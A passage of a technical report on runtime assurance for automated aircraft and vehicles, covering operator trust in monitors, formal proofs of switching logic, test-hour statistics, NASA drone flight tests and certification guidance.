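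Researchers know more about how often drivers switch systems off. Ian Reagan and colleagues at IIHS checked nearly 1,000 cars that owners had brought to dealers for servicing. Front crash prevention was on in 93% of the cars that had it, but lane departure warning or prevention was on in only 51%. A likely reason is that lane systems react to many harmless movements, while a driver may go months without a collision warning. IIHS later found lane systems on in close to nine in ten cars, so drivers' use of these systems can change. Designers should measure how often drivers switch off each system, and measure again after changing it.

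### Relying on a system beyond its limits

The opposite error is to take risks because the system is there. Three of the 15 test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that having Auto GCAS would change how they flew, and one said he had been more comfortable flying lower with it. The designers had assumed that pilots would fly as they had before.

The chevrons are the most likely route to this kind of misuse. They show how close the aircraft is to an automatic recovery, so a pilot can use them to fly closer to the ground. Test pilots who worked on the system's development generally wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested its use in operations wanted them on. By the third year of the field study, pilots were using them in training and operations for strafing (diving to fire at targets on the ground). This could be a sensible use of better information, or pilots could be starting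 to depend on a cue that the designers meant to help them anticipate a recovery. Only flight data could show whether those dives became lower.

Measurements of drivers provide some evidence of the same effect. In a Norwegian study from 1997, Fridulf Sagberg and colleagues found that taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead more closely than taxis without them. The study did not assign brakes to drivers at random, so other differences between the taxis could have contributed.

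Riskier behaviour doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit. If a system prevents 98% of crashes, pilots would have to get into dangerous situations 50 times as often before the number of crashes returned to its old level. If it prevents 49%, twice as often would be enough. The 49% figure for automatic braking comes from comparing actual crashes, so it already includes any change in how people drive. The 98% figure for Auto GCAS is based on accidents that happened before pilots had the system, so it doesn't account for any change in how they fly.

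The calculation also assumes that the system will keep preventing the same share of crashes. Pilots who fly lower may get into more situations it can't handle, or may be flying low when it isn't working. Taiwan lost an F-16V in January 2026, before its fleet had received Auto GCAS. A former instructor warned against blaming the crash on the system's absence, noting that the system depends on data from the mission computer and can't act if that computer fails (NOWnews, *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？*, 2026). A pilot with the system would therefore need to know at once when it had stopped working.

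Such limits will matter to more pilots as the system spreads. Taiwan aims to equip its F-16s by the end of 2027. Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reports that Israel has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to equip its own, and Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) names Lockheed Martin as the supplier. The first American pilots had heard of almost no saves when they started using the system. Pilots in Taiwan and Israel will have heard of 12, so they may start out trusting it too much instead of too little.

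### Trust in one monitor or in all of them

An operator with several monitors may trust each according to its own record, or let one bad monitor lower their trust in all of them. In *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, Mator and Piper call the first component-specific trust and the second system-wide trust. They cite a 2009 study by Keller and Rice, in which errors by unreliable aids lowered people's trust in reliable ones.

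Mator and other researchers tested whether the same happens with experienced fighter pilots. Thirteen pilots supervised four drones on an attack mission in a realistic cockpit simulator. Each pilot flew six scenarios. In four of them, one drone lagged behind the formation before correcting itself, and in the other two all the drones flew perfectly. Pilots had 20 seconds to report an error before a controller told them about it by radio. At the end of each scenario they chose one drone to strike a target, so the researchers could measure trust by behaviour as well as by ratings.

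Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* that an unreliable drone did not significantly lower pilots' trust in the reliable ones, but it did increase their workload. Some scenarios used two differently named types of drone, which might have helped pilots judge each type separately, but this made no detectable difference.

With only 13 pilots, the study could easily have missed a small effect, because a simple paired comparison of that size reliably detects only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The error was also mild, easy to see and clearly the fault of one drone. The pilots' experience may explain why the result differs from Keller and Rice's, but so may any of these features of the error.

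Operators of a monitor ensemble often can't see which monitor made an error. Suppose that over some period monitor A gives one true alert and one false one, while monitor B gives one true alert and nine false ones. If the display shows only "drift", the operator can learn only that 2 of the 12 alerts are true, or 17%. If it names the monitor, the operator can learn that half of A's alerts are true but only a tenth of B's, and trust each monitor accordingly. Naming the monitor helps only if the operator sees enough alerts to learn the difference and has time to act on it.

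### Displays that explain an intervention

NASA's EVAA, the architecture that ranks competing recoveries by consequence, has an *intent manager* to show a person what the automation is doing. *Design and Evaluation of Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture's (EVAA) Intent Manager Interface*, by Brown, Skoog and colleagues, describes a planned ground station with several displays. Two show the manoeuvres that remain viable for avoiding the ground and other aircraft, and a third evaluates approaching aircraft. An operator who saw an unexpected left turn could check whether traffic had ruled out a climb.

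The team planned simulations with human operators but reports no results. It proposes to collect ratings of workload, usability and display quality. These would show whether operators find the displays easy to use, but not whether they trust EVAA more when it is right than when it is wrong. To test that, the researchers could include some wrong recoveries and compare how often operators override wrong and correct ones.

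The Air Force's STARS programme gives the operator more control. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips et al., 2025) describes a neural network that flies a satellite near other spacecraft. A runtime assurance system enforces 14 safety constraints, mostly by adjusting the network's commands. The operator sees both the action the network commanded and the one the satellite took. This is especially useful when the system acts as a filter, because there is no clear moment of takeover to announce. A growing gap between the two actions could show that the network increasingly depends on the filter.

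The STARS researchers found that networks trained with runtime assurance came to depend on it in risky states unless the training penalised each intervention. This resembles the concern about pilots and the chevrons, although a designer can penalise a network during training far more easily than change a pilot's habits.

STARS operators can also set safety limits and mission constraints, choose among trained networks, and override the automation with scripted commands. Adjustable limits could reduce nuisance interventions, since the operator may know that a mission needs a closer approach than usual. But an operator annoyed by interventions could loosen a limit until the recovery no longer has time to work. A safer design would let operators set limits only within a range engineers have verified, and show how much margin each setting leaves.

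The programme designed its interface with members of the US Space Force and drew on earlier research on trust, but left studies of the interface's effectiveness to future work. More recently, *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) tested a related idea with pilots who did other combat tasks during live manoeuvres while simulated autonomy appeared to control the aircraft. Pilots performed better, reported more trust and had a lower workload when a system helped them divide their attention between the autonomy and these tasks.

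The experiment supports helping operators decide when to watch the automation, but it didn't test whether they benefit from knowing which monitor acted. More trust is an improvement only if pilots had trusted the autonomy too little before. A stricter test would make the autonomy less reliable partway through and measure whether the pilots' trust and the time they spent watching the autonomy changed to match.

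## Testing the whole arrangement before and during use

Pilots came to trust the F-16's ground collision system only after long flight tests and several years of service. An assessor approving a new system for the taxiing aircraft has no such history and should ask for six kinds of evidence. They should be gathered roughly in the order below, because a late change to the switching logic would mean repeating the tests that follow it. The coverage check supplies the list of conditions to test.

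| Evidence | For the taxiing aircraft | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the switching logic | Braking from any state in which the switch can act keeps the aircraft within 1.5 m of the line | Whether the real aircraft matches the model |
| Tests of each monitor | Misses and false alarms of monitors A, B and C in dry, wet and dark conditions | Whether the monitors fail together |
| Tests of the ensemble under shared faults | Lost satellite signal with hidden paint; a map that is a metre out | Faults that nobody thought of |
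| End-to-end timing | Longest delay from drift to full braking, with the computer busy | Delays from later wear or updates |
| Trials with representative operators | Response to an unexpected warning of poor light | Behaviour after months of use |
| Records from operation | Alerts, switches and near misses per hour | Hazards that have not happened yet |

### What a formal proof establishes

At NASA, Slagel and colleagues wrote a general model of the Simplex architecture in PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The primary controller in the model can do anything within stated physical limits, such as a maximum acceleration. The monitor checks its condition at least once every *τ* seconds. A designer who wants to show that such a system never breaks its safety limit has to prove three things:

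1. The machine starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition holds or the recovery controller could take over.
2. While the primary controller runs, the machine stays safe between checks, and whenever the monitor's condition fails, the machine is in a state that the recovery controller can handle.
3. From any such state, the recovery controller keeps the machine safe for as long as it runs.

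PVS has already checked that these three conditions together guarantee safety, so each new design needs only the three smaller proofs.

In the braking example, a vehicle starts at rest with a distance *L* in front of it and can speed up or brake at no more than *A*. The proof holds if checks are at most √(*L*/*A*) apart. With 8 m of room and a limit of 1 m/s², that is 2.83 seconds. In that time the vehicle can cover 4 m and reach 2.83 m/s, which leaves the 4 m it needs to brake. If the checks were 3 seconds apart, it could cover 4.5 m and need another 4.5 m to stop, for a total of 9 m.

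*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, extends the model to systems that return control to the primary controller. The designer must also prove that the monitor's original condition holds whenever the primary controller resumes. A separate rule shows only that the machine can get back to that condition in at least one possible run, so a system could satisfy the rule and still sometimes stay in recovery indefinitely.

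A proof covers only the formulas in the model, so the assessor has to check that these are the right ones and that the flight software uses them. One of the paper's examples is a drone that must not get too close to the drone ahead. The printed switching condition requires a smaller gap when the monitor checks less often, but it should require a larger one. Suppose the follower can close the gap at up to 10 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s², must stay 5 m away, and has a monitor that checks once a second. The printed condition lets the primary controller continue at a gap of 30 m. The follower could then close 10 m before the next check and another 25 m while braking, and hit the leader. The mistake may be only in the printed text, not in the files that PVS checked, but an engineer who copied the formula would build an unsafe monitor.

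Even a correct proof leaves three assumptions to test: that the sensors are accurate, that the recovery controller can bring the machine back to safety, and that it acts in time. The model gives the monitor the machine's true position, but a real satellite receiver may be a metre out. In another of the examples, a fixed-wing drone that strays from a circular area turns until it faces the centre and flies back. The proof needs a buffer around the circle at least as wide as the distance flown between checks plus the diameter of the turn. At 20 m/s, with checks every half second and a turn rate of 29 degrees per second, that is about 90 m. But the model leaves out wind, and an 8 m/s wind would carry the drone about 50 m in the 6 seconds or so it takes to make half a turn. In Desai and colleagues' drone simulations, every crash happened because the recovery controller ran late, even though the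 switching rule had been proven.

The method also doesn't extend easily to a person. If a pilot were the recovery controller, the third condition would require a proof that the pilot keeps the aircraft safe, starting from any state in which the monitor might hand over control.

### How many clean hours are enough

If false switches occur at random at a rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−*rn*). This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So if a test of *n* hours produces no false switch, the assessor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours therefore takes about 3,000 hours without a false switch. One aircraft that taxis for an hour a day would need more than eight years to complete this test, and 20 such aircraft would need about five months.

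A test that is not quite clean has to run longer.

| False switches during the test | Hours needed to show fewer than one per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6,300 |

The assessor should fix the length of the test in advance. Otherwise the developer could keep restarting the test until a run had no false switches by luck. Even a system with a true rate of one false switch per 10,000 hours, ten times better than the requirement, has a 26% chance of failing the test by making at least one in 3,000 hours. The calculation also assumes that the test hours resemble normal use, so 3,000 hours on dry summer mornings would be weak evidence of how the system performs in winter.

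Engineers can't measure the miss rate in the same way during normal running, because a monitor can miss a hazard only when one occurs, and hazards are rare. To show that the monitors miss fewer than 1% of drifts, the assessor needs about 300 drifts with no miss. In the earlier example, a real drift happens once per 1,000 hours, so 300 of them would take 34 years of continuous taxiing, and the aircraft could run onto the grass after any miss. Engineers therefore have to create the hazards by steering the aircraft off a line painted on a wide apron, adding a false offset to recorded sensor data, or simulating the whole aircraft.

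Engineers choose which hazards to create, so their tests can leave out the difficult ones. In the earlier example of heavy rain, a test with 300 dry drifts would measure the 1% miss rate for easy drifts but not the 41% miss rate for wet ones. The assessor should ask for a separate result in each condition that could make detection harder, with enough drifts in each to support a conclusion.

### Shared faults, timing and operators

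Running the monitors on the same created drifts also shows whether they fail together. If each monitor misses 5% of 1,000 drifts and the misses are independent, any two monitors should both miss about 2.5 of them. If the monitors instead share a tenth of their misses, as in the voting example, both should miss about 7. Testing each monitor separately would not reveal this difference. The engineers should also deliberately cause the likely shared faults, for example by shifting the map by a metre or restarting the power supply that all three monitors use.

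To test timing, the engineers should feed a drift into the sensors and measure the delay until the brakes reach full pressure. The assessor needs the longest delay, because the average could be 0.2 seconds even with an occasional delay of 0.6 seconds, and the taxiing aircraft has only 0.3 seconds.

Trials with operators need more people than designers usually expect. If all 20 operators in a trial respond in time, the true share of late responses could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the share is below 5% takes 59 responses, all of them timely. Each should come from a different person, to avoid the practice effect seen in the takeover studies. The trial should also include the usual false alerts and number of vehicles, since studies of operator load found that both can affect responses.

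### NASA's flight campaign

NASA applied several of these steps to a small drone. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, by Ancel, Moore and colleagues, describes 115 flights in two phases. In the first 61, between August 2021 and July 2022, the monitoring computer had no connection to the autopilot and only logged the manoeuvres it would have ordered. In the remaining 54, flown up to October 2023, the computer could carry out those manoeuvres.

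| What the system monitored | What triggered a manoeuvre | Manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to buildings and trees | Less than 15.2 m | Hover |
| Battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land immediately |
| Pilot's radio link | Link lost | Fly to an assigned landing point |
| Satellite navigation | Too few satellites or too uncertain a position | Land immediately |
| Geofence | The drone would fall across the boundary if it lost power | Land immediately |
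| People below | A likely loss of control combined with likely casualties | Fly to an assigned landing point or land immediately |

If several monitors reported at once, immediate landing took priority over the assigned landing point, and hovering came last.

The team first tested the decision software, which had more than 90,000 possible test cases, according to Neogi, Young and Dill in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*. The engineers judged 472 of these to be relevant failure cases, and 92 remained after they removed duplicates. They ran all 92 with flight logs and a simulator, fixed the design errors they found, and ran them again. Reducing the number of cases made the work manageable, but any dangerous case that the engineers wrongly judged irrelevant stayed untested.

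In the flight tests, the team simulated most of the hazards in software. The range was empty, so they added virtual buildings and crowds to the drone's map. Interfering with the motors could have damaged the drone, so they instead set a constant strong wind in the software, which raised the assumed chance of losing control. Flying over a virtual crowd was then enough to trigger a manoeuvre.

The system applied its priorities as the designers intended. On flight 97 it ordered two hovers, a flight to an assigned landing point, and an immediate landing, and it twice correctly ignored a lower-ranked request to hover. But the immediate landing began above a dense virtual crowd. The flights tested whether the software gave the command specified in its table, and the table itself may still be wrong. The pilot took back control within seconds, and the tests did not evaluate what the autopilot did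 after each change of mode.

*Testing of Advanced Capabilities to Enable In-time Safety Management and Assurance* (Moore, Young and colleagues, 2024) gives results for more of the flights, including some that did not go to plan. On flight 98, the pilot hovered over the last waypoint waiting for an order to land, but none came, and the flight summary gives no cause. On flight 115, the telemetry link weakened and the autopilot's own failsafe sent the drone towards a landing site while NASA's system was recommending no change. An assessor should therefore ask about every safety function on the aircraft, including those that came with the autopilot.

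Another component checked whether the autopilot could safely carry out each order. Every order in flight was valid, so only laboratory tests made it refuse one. The team was developing a way to inject faults at start-up and check them on each flying day. Similarly, only three hazards (obstacles, people below and a low battery) triggered manoeuvres in the active flights that Moore and colleagues analyse. The earlier logged flights covered each hazard alone but only some of the combinations.

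Ancel and colleagues found no significant delays, with outputs at least once a second. Whether that is fast enough depends on the drone's speed. At its usual setting of 5 m/s, the drone covers the 15.2 m to an obstacle in about 3 seconds. The monitor compared positions twice a second, so waiting for that check and then for the next output could take 1.5 seconds, during which the drone would cover about half the distance.

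The campaign provides good evidence that the parts work together, but it can't establish error rates. If each flight lasted 15 minutes, the drone flew for about 29 hours. Even if it made no false manoeuvres in that time, that would show only that the rate of false manoeuvres was below about one per 10 hours. The campaign also didn't study how pilots respond. The pilot knew that hazards were coming and was there to steer the drone past them.

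### Logging, alerting and then acting

Developers could introduce automatic action gradually, following NASA's two phases. They could also use the design's intermediate option as a separate stage. Neogi and colleagues explain that an early geofence warning made the drone hold its position until the pilot decided what to do, while an urgent one made it land at once.

| Stage | What happens when the monitors report | What the developer can learn |
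|---|---|---|
| Silent logging | The computer records the action it would have taken | False switches per hour, at no risk from the switch |
| Alerts | The operator also receives a warning | Response times, and which alerts operators consider needless |
| Automatic action | The switch changes controllers | Whether the recovery works and what harm a false switch does |

Silent logging is the easiest way to collect the 3,000 clean hours. But the switch provides no protection until the final stage, and an alert comes too late to protect the taxiing aircraft from a drift. The early stages therefore need some other protection, such as a lower speed on a wide apron. Having a person steer during the logging stage would also be safe, but the aircraft would then rarely enter the states that the neural network steers it into, and the monitors might look better than they are.

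In the second phase, NASA's pilot could open a relay that cut off the monitoring computer's commands while the autopilot kept flying. A similar cut-off would let the developer return to the previous stage immediately if a recovery went wrong.

### NASA's guidance and what regulators accept

Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, set out NASA's preliminary guidance, which carries a 2022 report number. It requires runtime assurance to be simpler than the system it watches and to do no harm itself. Several recommendations match the assessor's steps:

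- The developer verifies that the recovery controller is safe from any state in which the monitor might call on it.
- Conditions that disable the primary controller must not disable the monitor or the recovery controller.
- Several monitors and their recoveries must not conflict, and switching must not make the aircraft unstable.
- The system records the monitoring data that engineers need for later analysis.

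Brat and Pai's guidance is stricter on one point than the ASTM industry standard, which presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance. They say that a developer who uses runtime assurance must still meet the normal assurance obligations for the primary controller, because the combined system may behave unexpectedly. This leaves developers with the original problem, since nobody yet knows how to meet those obligations for a large neural network.

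Regulators have not settled how to certify these systems. Neogi and colleagues wrote in 2022 that runtime assurance did not usually earn credit towards certification. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to consider uses one at a time, according to Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*. A US government report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence. Another, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), proposes a structured safety argument for a function at level A, the most demanding assurance level. This is a research proposal and does not commit the FAA to approving such a system.

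SAE International and EUROCAE are also preparing an industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). An August 2025 presentation on the standard gave June 2026 as the target for publication. A developer who wants to rely on runtime assurance should therefore agree early with the regulator on what evidence will count.

Human response gets the least attention. Brat and Pai include a warning alarm among the actions a monitor may trigger, but none of their recommendations sets a response time for the person who hears it or calls for trials with operators. ASTM's 2017 edition at least counted a person's delay in the time budget. A system that relies on an operator could follow NASA's guidance closely without anyone having measured how operators respond, so the assessor has to ask for operator trials separately.

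### Records that prompt a redesign

Once the aircraft is in service, the operating company should record every event in the table, along with the hours of use and the hours when the system was off, so engineers can calculate rates. The limits are invented, like the aircraft's other figures.

| Event | What to store with it | Limit that prompts a redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Which monitor reported, the conditions, and whether the hazard was real | Share of true alerts falls below half the design figure |
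| Switch | Raw sensor data from the minute before, and the result | Six false switches within 2,000 hours |
| Override | The operator's reason, and whether the recovery was correct | Any override that stops a correct recovery |
| Late response | Times of the alert, the first control input and steady control | More late responses than the time budget assumed |
| Near miss | Greatest distance from the line | Any drift past 1.0 m that the monitors failed to report in time |

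The limit for false switches is six in 2,000 hours, which allows for chance variation. If the true rate is the permitted one per 1,000 hours, the company has less than a 2% chance of reaching the limit. If the true rate is four times the permitted one, the chance is about 81%. The limit for missed drifts is one, because the company can't risk waiting for a pattern.

A log that starts only when a monitor reports a problem will never include the problems the monitor missed. To find those, the company needs a separate record of where the aircraft went, such as a satellite track corrected after the flight, and someone has to compare it with the alerts.

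Records can also reveal a fault that no single monitor was built to detect. Moore and colleagues describe software that learns what normal flights look like and scores each new flight by how far it departs from them. The scores for one of NASA's drones rose steadily over the flights before a fault ended its service. The researchers suggest the fault may have been developing during those flights. This is one case analysed in hindsight, and a rising score would be useful only if healthy drones rarely produced one.

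A redesign makes some of the old evidence obsolete, since 3,000 clean hours with one threshold don't show how often a lower threshold would cause a false switch. If the company has stored continuous raw sensor readings, engineers can run them through the new monitor and recover much of that evidence in a few days. This won't show them how operators would have responded to the new monitor, or where the aircraft would have gone if it had acted sooner.
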